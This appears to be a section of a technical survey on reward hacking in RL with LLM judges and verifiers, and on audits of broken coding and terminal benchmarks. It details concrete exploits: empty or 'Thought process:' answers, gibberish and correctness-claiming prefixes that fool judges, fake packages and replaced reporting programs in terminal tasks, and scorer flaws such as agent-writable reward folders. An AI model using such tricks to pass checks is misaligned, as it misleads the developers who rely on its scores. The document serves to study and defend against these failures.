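### From criteria to a number

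Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula that turns a judge's verdicts into a reward. Each criterion k has a weight w<sub>k</sub>, which is positive for something the response should do and negative for something it should avoid. The judge sets g<sub>k</sub> to 1 if the criterion describes the response and to 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

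$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

It always lies between 0 and 1. A response gains by meeting the positive criteria and by avoiding the negative ones.

Suppose a user asks how to treat a mildly sprained ankle, and the rubric has three criteria:

- The response recommends resting the ankle and explains why rest helps (weight 5).
- It advises seeing a doctor if the ankle can't bear weight (weight 3).
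- It recommends running on the ankle the same day (weight −2).

One response says to rest the ankle but gives no reason, and it mentions neither doctors nor running. It fails the first criterion, which requires both a recommendation and an explanation, so it should get (0 + 0 + 2)/10 = 0.2. If the judge gives full credit for the recommendation alone, the reward is (5 + 0 + 2)/10 = 0.7. A response that also explained why rest helps would get 0.7 too, so the policy gets no extra reward for adding the explanation.

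The error also changes what GRPO reinforces. If four of eight rollouts recommend rest without a reason and the other four give no advice, a correct judge gives all eight 0.2 and the policy learns nothing from the group. The lenient judge gives the first four 0.7, so each of those four gets an advantage of +1.

Mahmoud and colleagues instructed the judges to mark a criterion as met only if every part of it held, with an exception for lists of examples. The judges still often marked criteria as met when only some parts held.

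### A weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and 19,800 science prompts. In each domain, they did one run with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and an otherwise identical run with GPT-OSS-120B, which is more accurate but costs much more.

A panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, served as the held-out scorer. It applied the same rubrics to the same responses, but its scores were never used as rewards. If the training judge's score rises and the panel's doesn't, the difference must come from the judges.

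The researchers wanted to know how many of the policy's new gains were real. Every 25 training steps, they looked for criteria that the training judge now credited but had not credited at the previous checkpoint. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these new credits that all three panel members reject:

$$E(t)=\frac{\sum w\,N_t\,U_t}{\sum w\,N_t}$$

The sums run over every criterion of every evaluation prompt. N<sub>t</sub> is 1 if the credit is new at checkpoint t, and U<sub>t</sub> is 1 if the panel unanimously rejects it. In the ankle example, if the judge newly credits the first two criteria and the panel rejects only the first, the exploitation rate is 5/8, or 62.5%.

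| Training judge | Domain | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The rise under the weak judge is better evidence of exploitation than the starting level, because an inaccurate judge will wrongly credit some criteria whenever the responses change, even if the policy has learned nothing about the judge. By the end of training, the panel unanimously rejected about two thirds of the new medical credits and three quarters of the new science credits. These rates are probably too low, because a credit doesn't count as exploitation if even one panel member accepts it.

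Accuracy on a fixed sample understated the difference between the judges. GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about two to four times as many criteria as GPT-OSS-120B on responses from the untrained model, and about seven times as many during training.

The weak judge's reward kept rising to the end of training, while the panel's score levelled off. The policy trained with the weak judge also stopped improving on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. Its score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316. In larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate in medicine also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

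Each configuration had only one training run, and the panel is an imperfect standard. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models with medical and science experts on other responses, GPT-OSS-120B, the strong judge, agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did. The panel therefore checks the strong judge using models of similar accuracy. If the panel members share its errors, its true exploitation rate is higher than reported.

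### How judges misread criteria

To find out why the judges wrongly gave credit, the researchers had GPT-5.4 describe each failure in one sentence. They grouped the descriptions into three kinds, and a smaller model sorted all 53,447 cases.

| Failure | What it would look like in the ankle example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Partial credit for a compound criterion | The response recommends rest but doesn't explain why it helps | 36.0% |
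| Treating something implied as stated | The response calls some sprains serious, and the judge infers the advice to see a doctor | 34.6% |
| Imprecise matching | The response discusses doctors in general, and the judge accepts that as the specific advice | 29.4% |

The most common error, at 32.9% of all cases, was marking a criterion as met when it required two things and the response did only one. Another 21.1% of cases involved accepting a response merely because it was on the right topic.

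These proportions hardly changed during training and were nearly the same for both judges and both domains. Training led the policy to produce more responses that triggered the judges' existing errors, rather than to find new ones. Because both judges made the same kinds of error, a developer could reduce them by rewriting the rubric, for example by splitting a compound criterion in two, though Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test this.

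### What the rubric leaves out

A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward a worse response if the rubric omits something important. Mahmoud and colleagues looked for this problem in the medical policy trained with the strong judge. The panel of three models compared its responses with those of the untrained model on 500 prompts. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it did not.

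Without the rubrics, the panel rated each response from 1 to 7 on several qualities. With training, completeness rose from 4.56 to 5.63, but factual correctness fell from 4.85 to 4.00, relevance from 5.91 to 4.82, and conciseness from 5.71 to 2.80. The overall rating fell from 4.91 to 3.89.

The content of the rubrics may be one reason. About 90% of their weight went to criteria that rewarded including something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms, a disclaimer or a style of formatting. Only 8.6% went to criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content. No criterion in the training data had a negative weight, so the second sum in the reward formula was always zero. A rubric can't list every way an answer might mislead or ramble, even though the facts a good answer should include are easy to list.

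The policy's responses changed accordingly, nearly tripling in average length from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The weighted share of presence criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for absence criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

Longer responses contained more false claims, but the proportion of claims that were false was not clearly related to the presence score. The factual correctness scale counts false claims, so a longer response gets a lower rating even if its error rate is unchanged. The instructions also required the panel to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The panel's preference for the untrained model therefore partly reflects these instructions. No human readers made the same comparison. Still, all three models rated the trained policy lower for conciseness,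 relevance and factual correctness.

Ratings fell less when the policy was trained with a stronger judge. In medicine, GPT-5.4's overall rating fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. To show that the missing penalties cause the remaining decline, researchers would need to train a policy on rubrics that include more of those penalties.

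### A stopping signal from the policy itself

Measuring the exploitation rate requires three frontier models at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose the self-internalization gap, a measure that requires only the policy and the rubrics. It compares how the policy behaves with and without the rubric in its prompt.

1. The researchers put the rubric in the policy's prompt and sample ten responses to each evaluation prompt.
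2. The policy computes the average log-probability per token of each response, first with the rubric in the prompt (ℓ<sub>with</sub>) and then without it (ℓ<sub>without</sub>).
3. The gap is the average difference over all the responses:

$$\Delta = \text{mean}\left(\ell_{\text{without}} - \ell_{\text{with}}\right)$$

The gap is normally negative, because the policy is more likely to write these responses when the rubric is in the prompt. It moves towards zero as the policy learns to write them without the rubric.

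This works because the policy can already satisfy a rubric that is in its prompt. On medical prompts, the panel gave the untrained model a score of 0.75 with the rubric in the prompt and 0.25 without it. The score with the rubric stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout training with the weak judge, so it provided a stable target.

In all four runs, the gap closely followed the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. Under the weak judge, the gap came closest to zero partway through training and then stalled or widened. The panel's score peaked within 100 steps of that point, while the training reward kept rising almost to the last checkpoint. A developer could therefore stop training when the gap stops closing.

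Stopping then would have helped only a little in these runs. With the weak medical judge and three policy sizes, the checkpoint with the highest training reward scored between 0.45% and 1.81% below the best panel score. The checkpoint chosen by the gap scored at most 0.13% below it.

The gap also can't show that a rubric is incomplete, because its target is a response written to satisfy that rubric. With the strong medical judge, the gap kept narrowing until the end of training, even though the panel that judged without the rubrics preferred the untrained model.

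### Checking answers against a reference

Checking whether an answer matches a reference is a much narrower task than applying a rubric. In mathematics, developers usually use a script with rules for comparing expressions. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, compared such scripts with language-model judges. More than 99% of the answers the scripts accepted were correct, but the scripts rejected an average of 14% of correct answers. They rejected a larger share of correct answers from stronger models, whose correct answers to complex questions were harder for the rules to match.

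To recover these answers, the researchers had a small language model recheck every answer the rules rejected. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using either the rules alone or the rules plus this judge as the reward. With an untuned 1.5-billion-parameter judge, the policy's best average across six mathematics benchmarks was 58.3%, compared with 55.1% for the rules alone. When GPT-4o graded the benchmark answers, the difference was smaller, with 60.4% for the combined reward and 58.4% for the rules alone.

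Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned the same judge to check answers better. On a fixed set of answers that the rules had rejected, its precision (the share of its acceptances that were right) rose from 68% to 73%, and its recall (the share of correct answers it accepted) rose from 49% to 62%. But after about 450 training iterations with this judge, the reward jumped while GPT-4o's assessment of the same policy didn't. Accuracy fell, and training eventually collapsed. The policy had learned to output a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or long stretches of meaningless text.

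The researchers then tested a range of judges on 471 problems, using wrong answers designed to fool them. The table compares the success rates of three kinds of attack with each judge's accuracy on the fixed set.

| Judge | Precision / recall | Prefix claiming the answer is correct | Empty symbols | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned 1.5B model | 68% / 49% | 21.7% | 23.6% | 20.8% |
| Same model, fine-tuned | 73% / 62% | 35.0% | 29.5% | 10.6% |
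| General-verifier | 90% / 86% | 22.1% | 5.9% | 18.1% |
| xVerify-3B | 90% / 78% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

General-verifier and xVerify-3B were equally precise on ordinary answers, but only xVerify resisted the attacks. xVerify gives a verdict directly, while the other judges write out their reasoning first. Huang and colleagues suggest that text imitating an explanation can disrupt this reasoning. Differences in training data could also be responsible, since both direct-verdict judges they tested were versions of xVerify.

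The attack tests didn't fully predict what happened in training. Fine-tuning the judge made it less likely to accept gibberish, but the policy still learned gibberish as one of its two exploits. A policy can keep producing variations until one passes, so an average success rate is a poor predictor of the best attack it will find.

### Answers with nothing in them

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a similar weakness in a much larger judge. In one of their training runs, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct compared each response with a reference answer. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and contained only the opening of a solution, such as "Thought process:" or "Solution", but the judge kept accepting them. Gupta and Joshi report that 94.26% of the outputs became "Thought Process:". This collapse resembled the one caused by the "python" trigger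 in the arithmetic experiment.

The policy probably found this exploit easily, because real solutions often begin with such phrases. It only had to stop writing after the first few words. Like the lists of names in the train puzzles, the same phrase also worked on many questions.

Zhao and colleagues then tested other judges on ten empty responses, including a blank space, a colon and the word for "solution" in several languages. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, Llama-3-70B accepted these responses 80.6% of the time on average and Qwen2.5-72B did so 66.8% of the time, while GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1 had much lower rates of 14.6% and 6.0%. Using a larger judge didn't reliably help, and neither did asking the judge to reason before deciding or taking a majority vote over several verdicts.

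Removing the question from the judge's prompt helped considerably. Huang and colleagues had added the question to their fine-tuned judge's prompt for context, which may have contributed to that judge's weakness.

Zhao and colleagues also trained judges that were harder to fool. They took the first sentences of 20,000 model-written solutions, labelled them as wrong answers, and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The resulting 7-billion-parameter judge almost never accepted the ten empty responses, none of which appeared in the added data, and its agreement with human graders stayed high. However, the added examples contained only openings, and Zhao and colleagues note that phrases from the end of a solution, such as a claim to have checked the result, might also fool a judge.

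Chance affects whether a policy finds such an exploit. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Li and colleagues in which 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly because the policy learned to submit empty outputs. The other five runs used the same kind of judge and did not collapse, so one successful run is weak evidence that a judge is safe.

A judge can be vulnerable even when its role is limited. The judge in Gaia2's scorer grades only free text, but when Froger and colleagues used an early version of the scorer as a reward, the agent learned to exploit it in search tasks, where the only scored action is a message containing the answer. The agent filled this message with increasingly complex strings that looked like code. They contained no meaningful information, but they overwhelmed the judge, which accepted the messages.

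The researchers added a second check on the style of the message, using the same criteria for every task. This stopped the exploit in follow-up experiments, and they saw no further reward hacking. They also test the scorer by altering correct action sequences in known ways and checking its verdicts, but note that these tests catch only behaviour someone has anticipated.

### Judging without a reference

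Some training methods give the judge no reference answer. In self-play, a single model writes answers, judges them and is trained on its own judgments, so the developer needs no labels. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested this with Qwen3-4B on GSM8K's school-level math problems. In each round, the model wrote and judged four answers to each of 128 questions. Zhou then trained it on pairs of accepted and rejected answers with direct preference optimization, which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely.

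The model had to answer in a short format without extended reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. Zhou checked its answers against an answer key hidden from both the policy and the judge. Self-play raised the judge's acceptance rate on the test set from 72% to 94%, but accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou instead rewarded answers that matched the key, accuracy rose by three points and the acceptance rate didn't rise faster than accuracy, so the inflation came from the judge's rewards.

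The size of this problem depends on how often the policy is wrong. If a is the policy's accuracy, the difference between the judge's acceptance rate and the true accuracy is

$$\text{gap} = (1-a)\,\rho^+ - a\,\rho^-$$

where ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ are again the false positive and false negative rates. The gap can never exceed 1 − a. At 20% accuracy, it could reach 80 points, and it actually reached about 74. When the model could reason at length, its accuracy before self-play was 84% and the gap was only about 9 points. The dramatic result comes from an artificially weak policy, but policies are also often wrong on the hard tasks that developers most want to train on.

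Zhou gave the policy's answers from before and after self-play to other judge models not used in the training. The new wrong answers fooled these judges too. These answers were shorter on average and cleanly written, with mistakes in the arithmetic.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before self-play | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy's own judge) | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
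| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma must all accept | 44% | 55% |

Requiring three judges to agree helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine frontier judges provided only about as much information as two independent ones. Shared errors also make agreement less useful when developers use several judges to approve a repair to a scorer.

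Training against all three judges at once raised the share of wrong answers that all three accepted from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a fourth judge, which Zhou had kept out of the reward, rose from 56% to 85%.

Zhou repeated the self-play experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge. In three of five runs, the acceptance rate rose without any gain in accuracy, while the other two showed no inflation. As in the experiment by Li and colleagues, whether the same setup failed depended on chance.

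### Selection without training

The inflation can also occur without training, when a judge is only used to select outputs. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems, then used the same model as a judge to choose among them without access to any tests. With one program per problem, the judge's acceptance rate exceeded the true pass rate by 20 percentage points. When the judge could choose from all 16, the gap grew to 59 points, while the share of chosen programs that passed the hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%. Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern when they used weak unit tests to select programs.

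### Solving the problem before judging

Zhou found that a judge makes far fewer errors if it commits to its own answer before comparing it with the policy's. When the judge was only told to recalculate the answer, it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers produced by self-play. It accepted only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer first, even though the policy's answer remained visible. Hiding the policy's answer until the judge had solved the problem worked equally well.

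This blind-solving method produced no false positives among about 380 wrong answers when it was used as the training reward. It prevented the inflation, but the policy's accuracy in mathematics stayed about the same.

Having the judge commit to its own solution first works only if the judge can solve the problem. Qwen3-4B solved about 93% of these problems as a judge, far more than it did as a policy restricted to short answers, so its solutions served as a fairly reliable answer key. In the programming experiment, the 1.7-billion-parameter judge usually wrote wrong solutions, and committing to one first increased the gap between its acceptance rate and the true pass rate from 59 points to 64. For an 8-billion-parameter judge, the gap fell from 38 points to 23.

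Blind solving also needs a final answer that a program can compare exactly, which medical advice and essays don't have. Zhou suggests that a judge could instead commit to a rubric before reading the response, but leaves this to future work.

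## Defective tasks and how audits find them

Test suites, judges and shared workspaces can all let bad work through, but a task can also reject good work. Suppose the designer of the second-largest-number task adds a test that requires an error for a one-number list, but the instruction never mentions such lists. A program that returns nothing for them is a reasonable solution, but it fails the test.

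Such defects are common in benchmarks built from real software projects. The developers wrote the tests to check one particular change and often settled its details in long discussions that the agent never sees.

### How a task goes wrong

One task in SWE-bench Verified is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, which state what kind of value a variable holds. The developers solved this with a new helper function, and their tests import it by name. That name doesn't appear in the issue, so a patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails with an import error. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) presents this task as an example of narrow tests, which enforce details of one particular solution.

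Other tests check for work that is not included in the task description. One task comes from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, and is based on a change that fixed three separate issues with one function. The description covers only one of the issues, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described issue correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

An instruction can also contradict the tests. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* gives an example from SWE-Bench Pro in which the agent must convert table-of-contents entries to text. The instruction specifies the format down to the spacing, and its examples have one space before the first vertical bar. The hidden tests require two, so an agent that follows the instruction exactly fails.

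A wrong reference solution has a similar effect if the designer uses its output as the expected answers. For example, a test built from HumanEval's faulty date checker would fail every program that correctly accepts 31 December 1999.

The workspace can be at fault even when the instruction and tests are sound. In the original SWE-bench, some tests could fail because of the operating system or the Python version. Tests that fail at random are called flaky. If each of 100 tests fails 1% of the time for reasons unrelated to the program, and the failures are independent, a correct program fails at least one test in 63% of runs. Hardware can also be inadequate. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) had to exclude some KernelBench tasks because the available share of a graphics processor had too little memory.

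### Effects on scores and on training

| Defect | Effect on a benchmark score | Effect in training |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require unstated details or extra work | Too low, except for models that guess or remember the details | Penalizes correct work and rewards memory |
| Instruction contradicts the tests | Too low for models that follow the instruction | Rewards ignoring the instruction |
| Wrong reference solution | Too low for correct programs | Rewards repeating the mistake |
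| Shallow tests | Too high | Rewards incomplete or wrong work |
| Flaky tests | Too low, and different from run to run | Adds random errors, which mostly slow learning |
| Broken workspace | Too low | Gives every attempt 0, so the policy learns nothing |

When a task rejects all correct work, every rollout usually gets 0 and the policy learns nothing from them. If 30% of the tasks in a training set are like this, 30% of the rollouts are wasted. A developer can drop tasks that the policy never passes, but this also removes sound tasks that are merely hard.

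A defective task can also reward errors over correct work. Suppose eight rollouts on the table-of-contents task are correct, except that one mistakenly uses two spaces where the instructions ask for one. Only that rollout passes. GRPO gives it an advantage of +2.65 and gives the other seven −0.38 each. On this task the scorer accepts some wrong work and no correct work, so the Youden index is negative and training favours the error. This follows from the formula, as OpenAI didn't train a model on such tasks. A habit of adding a space would do little harm, but training on many tasks whose scorers contradict their instructions could teach a policy to give less weight to instructions.

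In the arithmetic experiments of Egashira and colleagues, the policy could learn to avoid whatever the scorer rejected because the same rule applied to every problem. Unstated function names differ from task to task, so the policy has no general rule to learn. It can pass only by guessing the name or already knowing the project's later code.

Models sometimes know requirements that a task doesn't clearly state. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its researchers considered almost impossible. One of them, from Django, required a parameter called "edit_only" that the issue doesn't clearly ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. Rewarding a model on such a task reinforces recall of the project's history, and a benchmark score on it partly measures how much of that history the model saw in training.

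When a task's scorer rejects correct work, exploits are one of the few ways left to earn a reward. Such a task resembles the deliberately impossible tasks in ImpossibleBench and CheatBench, except that its designer doesn't know it is impossible.

### Review by engineers

Reading each task is the most direct way to find these defects. When OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024, three software experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems, and the 500 that passed became the benchmark. By early 2026, the best scores had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks.

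OpenAI reviewed 138 of the 500 tasks again (27.6%), choosing those that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. The review found serious defects in 59.4% of the 138 tasks: 35.5% had overly narrow tests, 18.8% had tests for unstated functions, and 5.1% had other problems.

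The selection makes 59.4% a poor estimate for the whole benchmark. Tasks that reject correct work have low pass rates, so a sample chosen for low pass rates will contain a large share of them. Even if all 362 unaudited tasks were sound, the 82 defective tasks found would make up 16.4% of the benchmark, despite three expert reviews of every task. The true figure could be higher, but the audit can't show by how much.

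The selection also made tasks with shallow tests unlikely to appear, because models tend to pass them. Wang and colleagues cite this audit as evidence that incorrect solutions can pass tests, but OpenAI reported the opposite error, in which tests reject correct solutions.

After this audit, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. In July 2026, it published a three-step audit of that benchmark's 731 public tasks.

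1. An automated filter read each task's instruction and tests along with models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken.
2. Agents based on OpenAI's Codex investigated the flagged tasks. They could run the tests and read the surrounding code, which often resolves an apparent ambiguity. After several independent passes, a researcher read the summaries and made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
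3. Five engineers reviewed each flagged task. They first formed a judgment from the instruction, the tests and the gold patch, and only then looked at the automated analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. The two reviews differed most on shallow tests. The engineers chose these as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents chose them for 4.1%. When the agents assigned a defect type, the engineers' labels overlapped with it in 74% of cases.

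Neither review examined the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both figures omit any defects the filter missed. Including some of those tasks in the engineers' review would have shown how often the engineers call an ordinary task broken. An independent audit of the full set, described in the online discussion *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable. That is lower than OpenAI's estimate, but it excludes tasks that are too easy to pass.

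Models sometimes pass broken tasks. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If models could pass only sound tasks, the highest possible score would be 72.6% by the agents' count and 65.9% by the engineers', so the best model must have passed at least 56 of the tasks the agents called broken, or 105 of those the engineers did. Shallow tests explain some of these passes. Others may come from memory or from looking up the fix, as Poolside's agent did. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its coding index in June because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

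### BenchJack

Engineers can judge whether a test is fair, but reviewing hundreds of tasks takes a long time, and they may not think like an attacker. Wang and colleagues built BenchJack, a tool that directs a coding agent to look for ways to score well on a benchmark without doing any of its tasks. A BenchJack audit has three stages.

1. **Reconnaissance.** The agent reads the benchmark's code and finds where an evaluation starts, which functions compute the score, and where the tasks and answers are stored. It then maps the trust boundaries, the points where something the agent under test controls reaches the scorer.
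2. **Flaw scan.** The agent goes through eight known types of flaw and searches for each one, with help from programs that detect risky code automatically. It records the location and severity of every flaw and the tasks it affects.
3. **Exploit construction.** The agent combines the flaws into an exploit and runs it, revising it to raise the score. The exploit must go through the benchmark's normal evaluation procedure and use only information and actions available to a model during a real attempt.

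The last rule separates what the auditor knows from what the exploit uses. BenchJack plans the exploit by reading the scorer's code, which a model under evaluation usually can't see. A successful exploit therefore shows that a model could cheat this way, but not how likely the model is to discover the method.

Wang and colleagues illustrate each type of flaw with a benchmark that has it.

| Flaw | Example |
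|---|---|
| Agent and scorer aren't isolated | SWE-bench Verified runs the patch and the tests in the same container |
| Answers are within the agent's reach | One part of NetArena publishes all 5,000 questions with their answers |
| Scorer runs the agent's text as code | AgentBench does this with some answers to database questions |
| Answer can give orders to a judge | WebArena puts the answer into the judge's prompt with nothing to mark it off |
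| Weak string matching | Some WebArena tasks accept a long list that happens to include the answer |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | MLE-bench doesn't treat a crash during scoring as a failure |
| Scorer trusts results the agent can change | FrontierSWE reads the reward from a folder the agent can write to |
| Agent has unnecessary permissions | An AgentBench container has control over software on the host computer |

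BenchJack audited ten benchmarks and reported 219 flaws. Its exploits got near-perfect scores on nine of the ten without solving any tasks. The exception was AgentBench, whose tasks are too varied for one exploit to work on all of them.

BenchJack built one exploit per benchmark, not one for each of the 219 flaws, and some flaws matter only in combination with others. Unrestricted internet access, for example, does no harm if nothing useful is online. Most flaws affected either a single task or every task in the benchmark. The most damaging were a lack of isolation and trust in results that the agent can change, because an exploit based on either can work on every task without any knowledge of the individual tasks.

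The researchers also turned the eight types into a checklist of 30 yes-or-no items for designers. The items include running the scoring code outside the agent's container, keeping answers off the agent's file system, and counting crashed tasks instead of silently leaving them out. One item that takes very little work is submitting an empty response to every task. Any task where that response scores above zero has a flaw in its scoring logic.

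Nearly all the checklist items guard against accepting bad work, and few would catch the defects that OpenAI's engineers found. A benchmark can pass the checklist even if a task requires a function name that its description never mentions. The advice to require exact or near-exact matches for short answers could also create new defects if a correct answer has several valid forms.

### Attacking the tasks directly

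Zhong and colleagues tested each of 1,968 command-line tasks by having models attack it. The tasks came from five collections, including Terminal-Bench, Terminal-Bench 2.0, and SETA, a large set of automatically generated tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 each received the task's instruction and a prompt to find a shortcut that would pass without solving the task. The models couldn't read the scorer.

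An attacker told to cheat may still solve the task honestly, so a passing attempt doesn't prove that the task is hackable. A language-model judge reviewed all 4,848 passing attempts and classified 3,632 (75%) as hacks. The researchers manually checked the first 49 tasks with a confirmed hack and found no mistakes. If those 49 were a random sample, up to about 6% of the tasks labeled hackable could still be mislabeled. The check didn't measure how many hacks the judge mistook for honest work.

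One SETA task asks the agent to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. Attackers found three unrelated ways to pass it. They installed empty packages with the right names, started a dummy process that looked like the display, or replaced the program that reports the resolutions. Blocking one of these would leave the other two open. Another task asked for a script that detects failing disks. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a script that ignored the diagnostic data and judged each disk by its file name, which contained a word like "healthy" or "failing".

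*Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) released the hackable tasks as a public dataset, with the 3,632 hacks and 2,352 honest solutions. The exploits are specific to each task and don't depend on the surrounding evaluation software, so they are harder to fix than a flaw that affects a whole benchmark. The dataset's documentation, quoted in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026), describes both "serious" exploits and "non-serious" hacks.

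### Fuzzing the scorer

An audit can also test the scorer without an agent or a workspace. One way to do this is fuzzing, a software testing method in which a program generates many unusual inputs to expose bugs. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) applied fuzzing to scorers before training begins.

The method starts with a few tasks whose correct answers are known. A program generates categories of altered responses, such as answers that contradict themselves, numbers slightly off the correct one, or code that works only for the visible tests. The scorer under test and a stricter scorer both grade each response. When the scorer under test accepts a response that the stricter one rejects, a developer examines it as a possible exploit, adds a check, and repeats the test with new alterations.

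Ray first tried this on scorers with deliberate bugs. The mathematics scorer accepted the first number that appeared anywhere in a response and passed 83.2% of the wrong answers. The scorer for tool calls, which are structured requests from a model to another program, passed 86.9%, and the one for code passed 55.7%. The stricter scorers passed none. For mathematics, requiring a marked final answer cut the wrong answers accepted from 100 of 120 to 28. A check for contradictions had no further effect, and a tighter numerical tolerance removed the rest.

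These exploits were also easy to find without reading the scorer. Ray sampled from a fixed set of response templates and found an exploit of the mathematics scorer within two attempts in 94 of 100 trials. A simple search that kept and varied high-scoring templates ended with an average reward of 0.967, but the stricter scorer accepted only 15.4% of the same responses.

These results are unsurprising, since Ray planted the bugs and wrote the test cases and the stricter scorers. A test on existing open-source software is more informative.

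| Scorer | Wrong responses accepted | Correct responses rejected | Responses it could read |
|---|---|---|---|
| math-verify | 10 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 90 of 100 |
| Final-answer checker using SymPy | 0 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 76 of 100 |
| jsonschema | 0 of 80 | No correct responses in the test | 0 of 80 |

In all ten of math-verify's errors, the response mentioned the right value in passing but didn't present it as the final answer in the required form. Whether these count as errors depends on what the designer wants, because Ray's rule is stricter than math-verify's. The SymPy checker avoided these errors by reading fewer formats. The 24 responses it couldn't read were all wrong answers, so the test doesn't show whether it would reject correct answers written in the same formats. Jsonschema had no false positives because it couldn't read any of the responses and rejected them all, so its result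 doesn't show whether it can tell a right answer from a wrong one. Reports of a false positive rate from fuzzing therefore need to include the share of responses that the scorer could read.

A related method tests the scorer on damaged copies of the reference solution's output. If a task asks for a table of measurements, the auditor might change one value, delete a row, swap two columns or empty the file. The scorer should reject every copy that is now wrong. If a wrong copy passes, the type of damage shows what the scorer doesn't check. Gaia2's tests with altered action sequences work in a similar way. The method takes little effort because it needs no attacker, but someone has to decide which changes matter, since a table with its rows in a different order may still be correct.

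Both methods are better at finding wrong work that passes than correct work that fails. To find the second kind of error, an auditor needs several correct solutions that differ from the reference. If the scorer rejects one of them, either the instruction or the scorer needs to change.

### Two counts for the same benchmark

Audits of the same tasks can give very different results. Zhong and colleagues found 13 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 hackable. Zeng and colleagues, a team that includes all six researchers from the earlier report, later reported 47.

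| | Zhong and colleagues | Zeng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks attacked | 1,968 | 1,860 |
| Passing attempts | 4,848 | 4,848 |
| Confirmed hacks | 3,632 | 3,632 |
| Hackable tasks | 323 (16%) | 409 (22%) |
| From SETA | 238 | 238 |
| From the other four collections | 85 | 171 |
| From Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 13 of 89 (15%) | 47 of 89 (53%) |

The three attackers, their access and the hand check of 49 tasks were also the same. The identical numbers of passing attempts and hacks strongly suggest that the second report covers the same attacks as the first. The number of tasks the hacks belong to changed only outside SETA, and not because the tasks became easier to exploit or the attackers became stronger.

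The reason for the change is less certain. The Terminal-Bench collections overlap and both reports merge duplicate tasks, so a new merging rule could have counted some tasks under Terminal-Bench 2.0 that the first report counted under another collection. But this would not double the total for the four collections, and merging fewer duplicates should have raised the number of tasks attacked, which fell by 108. *Terminal Wrench* gives a third total, 331 tasks, for the same 3,632 hacks. The attempts are public, so an independent count of the Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks among them could settle the question. Until then, neither 15% nor 53% is safe to quote without its source.

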